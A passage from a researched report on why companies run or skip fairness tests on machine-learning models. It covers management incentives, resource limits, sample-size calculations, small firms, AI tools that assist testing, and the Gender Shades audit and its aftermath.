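None of these surveys reports what happened in a particular case. Researchers could ask practitioners whether anyone requested a fairness test of the last model they released, who requested it, and whether the team ran it. The answers would depend on memory, but they would show whether requests came from managers or customers and allow a comparison between models with and without a request. Even that comparison could mislead, because managers may ask for tests mainly on high-risk models that the team would have tested anyway. An experiment could avoid this problem by assigning requests at random, but only two of the 161 studies in the 2026 review included a controlled experiment of any kind.

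The surveys also missed many people who could explain why companies do not test. Ferrara and colleagues excluded anyone who had never worked on a fairness-critical project. The survey on toolkit adoption gave priority to people who already knew the software, and Deng and colleagues recruited partly from communities interested in fairness. Developers who have never run a fairness test might say that nobody asked them to. But if many of them had ignored such requests, stakeholder demand would look like a much weaker influence than the answers of those 24 people suggest.

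## How do superiors and company incentives decide the matter?

At large technology companies, a product manager usually decides whether a team has time to test for fairness, and the company judges that manager mainly on launches, user numbers and revenue. This helps explain why a practitioner with a free toolkit and an interest in fairness may still not run a test. A request from a superior can prompt one, although staff sometimes satisfy the request by filling in a form.

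More than 120 of the 161 studies in the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues mentioned that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. This is a count of papers, not companies, and some of the papers rely on people whose job is to promote responsible AI and who would naturally want it to rank higher. Their accounts of who controls schedules and budgets are still useful, because they have to negotiate with the people who do.

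### From company goals to a test

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people about these negotiations. All but four specialised in responsible AI or a related field, mostly at technology companies with thousands of employees. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The sample may therefore over-represent people with a grievance, or those whose employers had less to hide.

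In the process they describe, a company's leaders first choose a few headline figures, known as North Star metrics, such as revenue or monthly users. Leaders also set launch dates, often to beat investors' expectations. Each product team has its own targets that contribute to the headline figures, and the product manager divides the team's time and money to meet those targets. The same budget has to cover a fairness test and any new data or relabelling it requires.

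Teams can skip a fairness test in this process even if nobody forbids it. Most product teams were friendly to the responsible AI staff who approached them, and one interviewee recalled pressure to launch but no hostility. But if none of a team's targets covers fairness, a manager who schedules a test takes time away from work that counts towards those targets. One interviewee had been told early on that it "would have just changed everything" if the chief executive ever made fairness a North Star metric.

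Some managers see no need for a fairness test, and others may not know whom to ask for help with one. A director at one large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never had to consult its fairness team, because launches had their own reviews and metrics. He also said that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics, however, had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. In a small, informal poll, the researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at big technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company, meaning staff who find and reduce harms from its AI systems.

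### What the company rewards

Practitioners also have their own careers to consider. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, all of whom did some responsible AI work. Eleven did it as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 did it by themselves. Their employers most often measured them on work that brought in revenue, and volunteers had trouble fitting their responsible AI work into their performance reviews. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to be released. Some of those volunteers had risked their own promotions to do so.

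*Pragmatic Fairness* (Smith, Burke and Fiesler, 2025) reports similar accounts from interviews with 21 fairness experts in universities and industry. Smith's doctoral dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025), covers the same interviews at greater length. One expert described colleagues who sincerely believed that fairness work was right but had too much else to do, including the work that would get them promoted. Persuading such people that fairness matters would achieve little, since they already agree.

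Fairness is also hard to turn into a target. Ali and colleagues heard that when responsible AI staff recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked what score they had to reach, perhaps 80% or 85%. There was often no clear answer. The four-fifths rule gives a number for hiring in the United States, but a team building a video recommender has no equivalent. An engineer can more easily show that a model raised revenue by 2% than that it became fair enough.

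A company could choose its own metric, but some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than missing ones. For example, a team rewarded for closing the gap between men and women might ignore a larger gap between older and younger users.

There is some evidence that rewards make a difference. Deng and colleagues cite recent studies in which companies had begun judging some practitioners partly on whether they documented model evaluations. These practitioners kept doing so even though it was laborious. The evidence concerns documentation, but a company could reward fairness tests in the same way.

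### When the fairness team can only advise

Setting up a responsible AI team does not by itself give fairness much weight. In 2022, Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 practitioners who built recommender systems, the software that chooses which products, posts or videos a person sees (*Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, 2025). The practitioners worked at seven companies, each of which had more than a billion customers a year and some kind of fairness team.

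All 11 practitioners felt they had an explicit duty to assess and improve fairness, yet all spent 10% or less of their time on it. Most were neutral about spending more. One wished for more time but thought the current split made sense because the organisation gained more from improving "important" metrics. The practitioners did test their systems, typically writing more than five new fairness measures per project, but they thought fairness problems could wait, unlike outages, which they treated as emergencies.

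The fairness team typically joined only after testing on real users had begun, and most practitioners said they could choose whether to act on its advice. One practitioner normally agreed if the team asked to remove a single feature, but a request that involved a lot of work led to "another broader discussion". Small fixes are therefore more likely to go through than large ones, however unfair the model is.

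The same practitioners dealt differently with company lawyers, who reviewed data requests at the start of a project and said which traits a model could not use. Practitioners described the lawyers' guidelines as clear and understood that a "no" was final. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to clearer communication and earlier involvement. Both probably helped, but lawyers also have the authority to refuse, and the study can't separate the effects of the three. A company could test the effect of authority by giving its fairness team the same early role and clear guidelines in every project, but the power to refuse in only some.

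The lawyers' influence does not necessarily lead to more testing either, because a team can obey a ban on using race in a model without comparing results between racial groups.

### Who can delay a release

Fairness specialists seldom have the power to hold up a launch. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if that meant getting in the way of a product. An expert in Smith's study said that product teams sometimes expressed interest in a fairness test but had no time that quarter, and asked the specialist to return in three to six months. The expert found this reasonable, but a test postponed that long would come too late to affect a launch planned for next month.

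A company could avoid some negotiation by letting the people who build a model also decide how to test it. One expert thought this would be a mistake, because those people want to ship quickly and have a conflict of interest. A separate team can be more independent, but it needs the builders' cooperation to run a test and somebody senior to enforce the result. Outside reviewers can also struggle to get their findings acted on. In a 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, which Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of auditors said they had made recommendations that were not carried out.

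Even when a company tests before release, the result may not be able to stop the launch. Three of Smith's experts said that they set no minimum level of fairness. They looked for the fairest model that stayed within a limit on lost business performance:

maximise F(m) subject to P(m) ≥ P₀ − d

Here F(m) is the fairness score of model *m*, P(m) is its business performance, P₀ is the performance the company expects, and *d* is the largest loss it will accept. One expert gave the example of a fraction of a percent in users' engagement with their feeds. Smith suggests that an ideal company might turn the rule around and protect fairness instead:

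maximise P(m) subject to F(m) ≥ F₀

Here F₀ is the lowest acceptable fairness score. Suppose the employer in the earlier hiring example has three models to choose from and judges fairness by the impact ratio.

| Model | Accuracy | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90.0% | 0.70 |
| B | 89.7% | 0.76 |
| C | 88.8% | 0.82 |

If the employer will give up at most half a percentage point of accuracy, it picks model B, which is fairer than A but still fails the four-fifths rule. If it insists on a ratio of at least 0.80, it picks model C. The difference is greater if only model A exists. The employer launches A under the rule the experts described, but under the reversed rule it can't launch anything until someone builds a better model, so there is a strong reason to build one.

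A few companies give reviewers some of this power. A small minority of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed said that their employers required an impact assessment at the start of a project, and that a committee had to approve any product it classed as sensitive. Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed what would help responsible AI work. Several groups wanted people at every level, from individual employees to oversight committees and board members, to have a veto that nobody could overrule for other reasons. The participants had chosen to attend because they cared about responsible AI. A company where many people hold an absolute veto might release very little.

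### Raising a concern without a mandate

Where nobody has formal power to insist on a test, the outcome depends on persuasion. Responsible AI staff told Ali and colleagues that they looked for influential people on each product team and avoided messaging engineers too often. One almost never used the word "fairness", instead offering to help teams make a better product. Another person told Rakova and colleagues about sending screenshots of a system's bad results to important coworkers. People also told Rakova and colleagues that being senior got managers to listen to their concerns, which suggests that managers might not listen to a junior data scientist with the same evidence.

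Persuasion can work, but it makes testing uneven. Some of the staff Ali and colleagues interviewed put most of their effort into teams that welcomed them and gave up on teams that did not, though teams that resist scrutiny may need it most.

Reorganisations can undo this work, because the specialists rely on personal relationships. An intern at a large technology company had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier projects had tried. This presumably makes testing harder, but the study did not count tests before and after a reorganisation.

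People who push harder may worry about their jobs. One interviewee called it risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on", because the process had no place for it. Another, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to discover a serious problem around a launch and have to become a whistleblower. He had no protection, and felt the company was asking people to deliver such news when they were not senior enough to make the decision. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who may also feel more obliged to speak up. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines.

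These accounts describe perceived risk. Ali and colleagues did not compare the careers of people who raised concerns with those of people who kept quiet, so their study cannot show how often companies punish people for speaking up. Fear of punishment could reduce testing even if punishment is rare, because employees must decide whether to speak up before they know how a manager will react.

### Settling for a satisfactory test

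Staff with little power often run a weaker test than they would like. Smith and colleagues trace this to competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need for leaders' support. They call this *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for accepting a good enough option when finding the best one would take too much time or information. The experts gave many examples, mostly from recommender systems.

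| Constraint | Fuller test | What practitioners do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to start quickly | List everyone the system could harm | Begin with harms the company already knows about |
| No access to users | Ask the people affected | Create test accounts for imaginary users |
| No demographic data | Compare results between groups | Measure inequality across the whole system |
| Limited resources | Check every trait on a list of 12 to 15 | Pick a few |
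| Leaders want proof of a problem | Look for harms before release | Respond to complaints from customers or on social media |
| Leaders want simple results | Choose the measure that fits best | Choose one that is easy to explain |

Some of these substitutes measure something different. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality across a whole system, is 0 if a music service recommends every musician equally often and close to 1 if it recommends almost nobody but one star. Suppose a service recommends five musicians 100 times each and five others 20 times each. The coefficient is the same whether the second five are all women or a mixture of men and women, so it can show that recommendations are concentrated but not whether the system treats women worse.

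Test accounts have a similar weakness. One team set up an account for an imaginary nurse in Bangladesh, followed some suitable pages and looked at what the system recommended. This might reveal an obvious failure, but the team still has to guess how a nurse in Bangladesh would use the service and what she would find unfair. The expert who described the method knew it could not replace real users.

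Smith defends these compromises as a way to make progress in companies that would not allow anything better, but admits that a test prompted by complaints comes after somebody has been harmed. One expert also argued that a crude measure can win support and be replaced by a better one later. This is reasonable as long as everyone knows what the team measured. Otherwise, an executive may hear that a system passed a fairness test without learning that nobody compared men with women.

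### Arguments that practitioners use on leaders

Practitioners who want more than a token test usually appeal to the company's interests, most simply its reputation. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Several said reputation was the main reason their leaders cared about responsible AI.

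Practitioners also argue that fairness pays over time. It costs less to fix a model before launch than after it has harmed people, and customers may stay with a company they trust. One of Smith's experts called under-serving a group of users "a market vulnerability", since a competitor could win them over.

The remaining argument is legal risk. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners present responsible AI work as a condition of doing business in regulated markets, and that both existing and upcoming laws can help their case. The argument works particularly well in companies with strong legal and compliance departments, where managers are used to considering such risks. All of this research records which arguments practitioners say they use and believe have worked, but none of it measured which argument produces the most testing.

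The main objection is that a company persuaded by profit will test only where testing is profitable. The review cites several studies in which companies adopted fairness tools largely for public relations, or followed ethical practices only when these suited the business. For example, the argument about under-served users gives a music service a reason to check whether its recommendations work for female listeners, who might otherwise cancel their subscriptions, but much less reason to check whether it recommends female musicians, if listeners are happy either way. Another of Smith's experts said that promoting less popular artists might not help revenue at all.

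Requiring a profit case can also wrongly place the burden of proof on the people concerned about harm, and it disregards harms that nobody can price. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement told Ali and colleagues that his job was to find proof that the platform's harms would cost more than slowing it down. He never saw strong enough evidence while he was there, so the company carried on as before.

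Practitioners reply that companies may not test at all unless someone can argue that testing is profitable. One of Smith's experts pointed out that a company with no revenue will close, ending its fairness work. Someone who needs a test approved next week can't wait for the company to change its values, and a test approved because of a weak argument can still uncover a serious problem.

Practitioners have good reason to argue for fairness tests on grounds of profit, but researchers and regulators should not expect that argument to produce tests for groups whose treatment has little effect on revenue. The legal argument can lead to tests for some of those groups, because a credible penalty makes unfairness expensive even when customers don't notice it.

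### Fairness checklists

Researchers have also tried to motivate staff to test, or at least remind them to. Fairness checklists, an idea borrowed from medicine and aviation, list questions to consider at each stage of a project. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Wortman Vaughan, Stark and Wallach developed a checklist with practitioners. They asked practitioners how they currently dealt with unfairness, what they wanted from a checklist and how it might fit into their organisations, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022). The study therefore recorded opinions about checklists and did not measure whether teams with a checklist tested more. The researchers accepted that a procedure alone cannot settle conflicts between values.

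Deng and colleagues reported that practitioners rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work at that time. By 2024, a study by Madaio and colleagues found data scientists and product managers rewriting checklist items to suit their projects and building them into their existing tools. This is better evidence that checklists are used, though it also doesn't count the tests performed. However, the more each team changes a checklist, the less the company can rely on every team having done the same checks. Yan and colleagues note that nobody has established how much teams can change a checklist before it stops being a standard.

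A checklist may do more if it leads to a conversation with an expert. People interviewed by Ali and colleagues doubted that ticking boxes would change a product by itself, but thought the answers could alert expert reviewers to a problem. That depends on whether the team answers honestly and the company has such reviewers.

### Stories for people who think it does not apply

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied staff who had little interest in responsible AI. They spent about 22 hours observing meetings at a technology organisation in 2023 and interviewed some of its staff. The organisation's governance team provided templates, training and personal coaching, but most data scientists still did the minimum. One skipped the sections on fairness, and another said straight away that a project raised no responsible AI concerns. One team filled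 in its templates after the work was finished, solely to show clients that it had complied. When managers asked directly, staff completed only enough to meet the formal requirement.

This complicates the finding that practitioners test when a superior asks. If the superior asks only for a completed form, practitioners can fill it in without testing, but they would find it harder to provide error rates for each group without a test. The evidence comes from one organisation, though the behaviour is familiar.

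Nahar and colleagues thought these practitioners had grown used to news stories about biased hiring and policing, and saw no connection with their own work. The researchers built a system that used a language model to write surprising, severe and concrete stories about harms that a practitioner's own project could cause. In one example, maintenance software postpones repairs to a lift because few people use it, and the disabled employee who depends on it gets trapped.

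The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already advocates of responsible AI. Each person looked for possible harms in their own project, first without stories and then with two. The researchers randomly assigned each person either the specially designed stories or ordinary ones that a language model had written from a simple prompt.

| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Designed stories |
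|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms named in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms named in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The designed stories clearly held people's attention, and because of the random assignment, they probably caused the difference between the groups. But the extra minutes include time spent on the stories, and one participant took 31 minutes to work through five of them. The system also wrote its stories from a list of types of harm, so some participants may have named new types because they had just read about them. That would still help a team decide what to test, but it is a smaller achievement than learning to spot harms unaided.

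The researchers did not measure whether anyone later ran a fairness test. Two months after the experiment, they wrote to 25 of the participants, and nine replied. The six who had read the designed stories described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection and checking labels more strictly. The three who had read ordinary stories reported no concrete changes. Nine replies are too few for a firm conclusion, and people who had changed something may have been more willing to reply. Participants also got a $35 gift card and about an hour to think about harms, whereas at work a manager would have to agree to the time.

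## What do deadlines, budgets and staffing do to testing?

Shortages of time, money and staff prevent some fairness tests and weaken many others. A team in a hurry may compare men with women but skip age and race, check only a few hundred records, pick whichever measure needs the least data, and never repeat the test after release. The results can be misleading, because a small test often finds no clear gap between groups even when there is one.

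### What an adequate test costs

Suppose a company has built a model that picks out patients who need follow-up care. The model misses 15% of the patients who need care in a large group and 20% in a small group. The company doesn't know about this gap, and wants a test with an 80% chance of detecting it (the test's *power*) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for this kind of problem. If the company tests equal numbers from each group, the formula is:

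n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people needed from each group, p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% false alarm rate and the 80% power. With miss rates of 20% and 15%, n is about 900.

All 900 must be people who need care, since the model can't miss anyone else. If the small group makes up 5% of patients and 10% of its members need care, only one record in 200 helps to measure its miss rate, so a random sample would need about 180,000 records to include 900 such people. If 10% of the large group also need care, about 105,000 records would be enough. That sample would include nearly 10,000 people from the large group who need care, which would make the estimate of their miss rate so precise that the estimate for the small group could be a little rougher. Sampling the two groups separately would reduce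 the total to about 18,000 records, but only if the company knows which group each patient belongs to before it picks the records.

Somebody also has to label each record by working out whether the patient needed care. The table is based on an estimate of one minute per record, which is probably too low.

| How the company picks records | Records | People in the small group who need care | Hours of labelling | Chance of detecting the gap |
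|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 105,000 | 525 | 1,750 | 80% |
| Half from each group | 18,000 | 900 | 300 | 80% |
| Half from each group | 10,000 | 500 | 167 | 55% |
| At random | 10,000 | 50 | 167 | 14% |
| At random | 2,400 | 12 | 40 | 7% |

The bottom row shows what one person could label in a 40-hour week. With that many labels, the chance of detecting the gap is barely higher than the chance of a false alarm. Even with 10,000 random records, the measured gap would have to reach about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant, more than twice its true size. A test like this usually misses the gap, and greatly overstates its size when it finds it.

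If the team measured a gap of 5 points in those 10,000 records, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −6 to 16 points, so the model might treat the small group slightly better or much worse. A manager who hears that there was "no significant difference" may nevertheless conclude that the model is fair.

Small tests are still worth running because they can catch severe problems. If the model missed 40% of the small group and 20% of the large one, a test on 10,000 random records would detect the gap about four times in five. Labelling also costs much less where an organisation already records the outcome, as hospitals do with readmissions.

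### Why quick tests are also narrow

Some fairness measures need less data than others. Singh and colleagues compare results for Black and white people in a model that predicts whether Americans earn more than $50,000. A test needs about 855 records to detect the 9-point racial gap in how often the model predicts a high income, and 1,379 to detect an 11-point gap in how often it correctly identifies high earners. It needs 6,540 to detect a 3-point racial gap in the model's results for people with lower incomes.

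The rate of positive predictions is the easiest of these measures to calculate, and it also doesn't require anyone to know people's true incomes. A hurried team therefore has a good reason to settle for the impact ratio, which doesn't account for who was qualified.

Testing more groups also costs more. To compare men and women within the small group with the same precision, the company would need about 900 men and about 900 women who need care. Some groups are too small to test at all. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes a "no-power" zone of group sizes at which a test can't detect discrimination, however large the disparity. A team may have good reason to leave out such a group, but its results won't show how the model treats those people.

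A good statistician can learn more from the same data. In simulations with 500 cases, *FairTree* (2026) compared ways of finding groups for which a model performs worse. One test detected the difference reliably even when the smaller group was 20% of the sample, while another often missed it whatever the group's size. Staff without statistical training may not know that the choice of test matters.

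Repeating the test after release multiplies the labelling work. If the company tested every quarter, it would need to label new records each time, and the 300 hours in the second row of the table would become 1,200 hours a year.

### Testing under a deadline

De Souza Santos and colleagues found several of these compromises in their case study of a South American software company with 1,200 employees. The 22 people they interviewed worked on four projects: sign language translation, facial recognition, language models for education, and predictive models for the energy industry. One said that "great pressure to deliver quick results" had hampered critical analysis of bias. Another said it had sometimes kept the team from investigating bias in depth.

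The teams mostly improvised their tests. Some altered images of people, changing their shirts, positions or the look of their hands, to see how the model responded. When they couldn't collect more images, some generated artificial ones with different lighting. Others relied on overall measures such as accuracy, although one participant noted that accuracy can hide poor performance when the data is unbalanced. Participants also said they lacked clear metrics and tools designed for testing AI.

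Artificial data is cheaper than recruiting people, but it can introduce new biases. One of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Navigating Fairness* (Pant, Hoda and colleagues, 2024) had this problem after adding artificial photos of people to a dataset, because the model learned to tell them from the real ones.

Shortcuts can also make later repairs more expensive. De Souza Santos, de Lima and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt*, call this "fairness debt", by analogy with the technical debt that programmers build up when they choose a quick fix over a better one. For example, a team that collects images without recording skin tone may have to recruit people again to test how skin tone affects the results. The paper, which appears to draw on the same interviews as the case study, also describes pressure from a client, who often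 asked "Okay, but what about the software?" when a team went back to the research literature to solve a recurring problem.

These accounts come from one company, and most of the interviews were short. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* covers a wider range of workplaces through interviews with 26 practitioners whose projects spanned 23 countries. Most worked in teams of four to 12 people. The interviewers asked how they measured fairness and balanced it against other goals.

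| Question | Answer | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness against performance, usability and deadlines | Fairness played no part in the decision | 16 |
| | Fairness was negotiable | 6 |
| | Fairness was a core value | 4 |
| Fairness against missing features | Features came first | 16 |
| | Fairness came first or equal | 5 |
| | Nobody considered fairness | 3 |
| | It depended on the feature | 2 |
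| How they measured fairness | Little or no evaluation | 12 |
| | General measures such as accuracy | 11 |
| | Measures designed for fairness | 3 |

One participant called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Another said there had been no trade-off because nobody had made fairness a requirement. Only three of the 26 participants used measures designed to compare groups or similar individuals. Eleven relied on accuracy and similar overall measures, and may have wrongly believed that they were testing for fairness.

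The categories are rough. The researchers counted one data science manager among those who left fairness out of decisions about deadlines, though this manager had used several fairness measures and Fairlearn. Evidently, someone can test a model carefully and still work for a company that won't delay a launch because of the results.

Pant and colleagues heard similar priorities from their participants, all of whom had dealt with a fairness problem at work. One said that the team needed a working version first and did not discuss bias until later. Another said that a team that missed its launch date might lose the work to someone else. These practitioners already knew that a model could be unfair, so lack of awareness can't fully explain such decisions.

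### Shortages of staff and data

Staffing affects who can run a test as well as how long it takes. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues describes the teams that do responsible AI work as severely understaffed, and most of the studies it covers mention the low priority of that work. Companies often assign engineers and data scientists to building models first, which leaves few people with the technical skills to test them. Specialists in design, user research and policy are also scarce, and those in such jobs often have little job security.

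The people who remain tend to take on work outside their official roles, and many studies link this to burnout. Some colleagues avoid responsible AI and choose projects with more resources. Studies from 2024 and 2025 report more dedicated positions, but still far fewer than in ordinary AI development. The review covers all responsible AI work, so its findings do not show how many people a company needs for fairness testing alone.

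Participants in several studies said that the product team's schedule and budget allowed only a superficial check for bias. In two of the studies, teams tried to recruit experts in the model's subject but did not have enough money and could not fit the work into the experts' schedules.

Data seems to be a more common problem than computing power. Of the 22 practitioners Pant and colleagues interviewed, 14 had trouble getting suitable datasets, while three mentioned a lack of technology and two a lack of people. Some datasets cost money, and one practitioner described having to decide whether to buy them. Another tried to have someone other than the model's builder write the evaluation code, but said companies usually couldn't afford this. When the builder also writes the test, their blind spots are likely to carry over into it.

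### Small firms and large ones

Small firms have fewer resources than the large technology companies that most researchers study. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people, mostly at start-ups but also at larger firms outside the technology industry, an investment firm and a city government. Eleven were seriously concerned about releasing a biased model, and one called this the "biggest business concern" for companies using machine learning, but their methods for finding bias were intuitive or improvised.

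Two models trained on the same data can have different flaws, so a large company may train several and release the best. Only the most technology-focused company in the study did this, and a small pet care start-up couldn't afford to. The start-up's model also got worse in unpredictable ways when the team retrained it on new data, so the team avoided adding more varied data until users' needs made it necessary. Such a company would also struggle to search for a less discriminatory algorithm, because that involves training and comparing alternative models.

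Other firms relied on their customers to catch mistakes. A health care start-up described its model's blind spots as low risk because a bad result might mean a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 or $60. Hopkins and Booth object that the patient might disagree, and that people tend to defer to a model even when they could do better alone. Most of these firms could not afford consultants to look for problems their own teams had missed.

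Hopkins and Booth found that individual employees at small firms generally had more say in decisions than those at large companies, so a data scientist who wants to run a test may not need a vice-president's approval, though they may also be the firm's only data scientist. Several studies in Deng and colleagues' review still describe start-ups as worse off overall, because they are under pressure to survive and lack dedicated teams.

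Small firms also face a statistical disadvantage. A start-up with 10,000 users needs as many cases as a company with 10 million to detect the same gap with the same certainty, so it may have too few users even if its managers want to test. A vendor could get enough cases by combining data from several customers if privacy rules and contracts allowed it, but the combined result might hide a problem at one of them.

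None of these studies counted how many tests small and large firms ran. Hospital surveys show that independent hospitals test less than members of larger systems, but hospitals are not typical businesses.

### Can AI make fairness tests cheaper?

AI agents can do some of the work. *FairAgent* (Dai and Zhang, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to look for bias in a dataset, prepare the data and apply a method for reducing disparities. Dai and Zhang report that it greatly reduces the time and expertise needed to develop a fairer model, but their evidence comes from experiments, not from companies using the system under deadlines.

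*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) presents an agent that checks code written by other AI agents. It identifies which demographic traits a task requires, reads the code for signs of bias, and repairs any problems over several rounds. This could catch a program that wrongly uses an applicant's sex. But the agent doesn't compare the program's results for different groups, so a company would still need a fairness test to find out whether a neutral-looking program harms one of them.

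Companies that build products on another firm's language model usually also pay for each query, which adds to the cost of testing. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) proposes a method of choosing queries so that an auditor needs fewer of them to estimate unfairness. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes a system that would let several auditors combine their results and share the cost. The system is designed to withstand false figures from a participant secretly working with the model's provider.

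These tools mainly reduce the cost of programming, analysis and queries. In the patient example, most of the cost came from labelling records. A language model might label some of them, but if it judged one group's needs less accurately, its errors would distort the test. The company would therefore have to check a sample of the model's labels by hand for each group. An agent also can't supply demographic data that nobody collected, or give a team permission to postpone a launch.

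### Is scarcity the cause, or a sign of low priority?

Companies find time and money for things they consider essential, such as security and legal review. When an employee of a large, profitable company says there was no time for a fairness test, the company may have chosen to spend the time on something else. It is also easier to tell an interviewer that there was no time than to admit that the test didn't seem important.

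The interviews with 26 practitioners partly support this view. When asked about challenges in identifying and applying fairness, only one person mentioned a lack of time, while 12 mentioned problems with data. Some of those who valued fairness said they would extend a deadline to protect it. Others met the deadline and told a supervisor or customer that fairness problems remained.

Many people at small firms were worried about bias but could do little about it. A start-up can't get more users to test by changing its priorities, and a firm that is about to run out of money can't easily delay its product. At a large company, the team that would run the test may also lack time and money because someone more senior has set its launch date and budget. In the small 2022 survey, only about half of practitioners expected their employers to give them enough time and resources to deal with a fairness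 concern.

Scarce resources are therefore a more convincing explanation for skipped fairness tests at small firms than at large ones, so the remedies differ. Shared datasets, cheaper tools or help with labelling could let a willing start-up run a test it can't afford now. At a large company, the same help might free staff to build more features, unless someone with authority over the schedule also asks for the test.

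## Do customers, journalists and outside researchers make companies test?

Three companies that sell face analysis software sharply reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women within months of an audit by outside researchers. This is the best evidence that people outside a company can make it deal with unfairness. There is much less evidence about customers, who could require a vendor to test but often don't seem to ask. The survey in which 92% of practitioners called stakeholder demand important did not separate customers and the public from managers.

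### The Gender Shades audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. The companies offered these products online to software developers, so the researchers could test them without special access. None of the companies stated in their documentation how accurate the products were on the standard tests for this task.

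Buolamwini and Gebru needed photographs of enough people from each group, but about 80% and 86% of the people in two existing collections had lighter skin. They therefore gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers reduced to "lighter" and "darker". Dividing the portraits by skin type and sex gave four groups, each with between 21% and 30% of the photographs.

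The products classified 88% to 94% of the photographs correctly, but they misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the photographs but at least 61% of each product's errors. The South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses, showed much the same pattern on their own, so differences in photo quality between countries can't fully explain the gap.

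### What happened after the audit

In December 2017, the researchers sent their findings privately to the three companies. About seven weeks later, the *New York Times* reported the findings and named the companies. This resembles a common practice in computer security, where whoever finds a flaw gives the vendor time to fix it before telling the public. IBM released a new version in 66 days, soon enough for Buolamwini to present results from it alongside the original study. Microsoft and Face++ took just over six months.

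Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018. They added Amazon, which was promoting its face recognition to the police, and Kairos, a small company that had responded publicly to the first audit.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error for lighter-skinned men, 2018 | Error for everyone, 2018 |
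|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% | 8.7% |

All three companies in the first audit improved most for darker-skinned women, and their overall accuracy also rose. Kairos and Amazon, which were not in that audit, had gaps similar to those the other three had in 2017. Raji and Buolamwini conclude that naming several competitors at once puts pressure on each of them, because none wants to be the one that did not respond.

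The named companies very probably improved more than Amazon and Kairos. Nobody tested those two in 2017, which weakens the comparison, because they could have been improving as well from a worse starting point. But to match even IBM's improvement of 17.7 percentage points, the smallest among the three named companies, Amazon would have needed an error rate of about 49% in 2017, roughly what random guessing would give. Kairos would have needed about 40%, worse than any product in the first audit.

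It is harder to show that publicity was the reason, because there were only five companies and the researchers did not choose at random which ones to name. Kairos also had far fewer resources than Microsoft or IBM. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, which suggests that the audit at least influenced them. Kairos evidently knew about the problem too, since its chief executive had written about it, but its product still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women, so being named in an audit may affect a company more than just knowing about one.

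### Did the companies start testing?

Raji and Buolamwini measured errors in the companies' software but did not check whether the companies ran their own fairness tests. IBM did run such a test, its own version of *Gender Shades*, and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17.0% that the researchers found. IBM counted only the results in which its software was at least 99% confident, while the researchers counted all of them. A company that tests because of bad publicity has a good reason to choose scoring rules that make it look better.

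Publicity may also lead a company to fix only what the public has heard about. The first audit described its photographs in enough detail for others to rebuild the collection, so a company could have tuned its product to those faces. Guessing someone's sex is also a different task from checking whether two photographs show the same person. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms on this second task in 2019, many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

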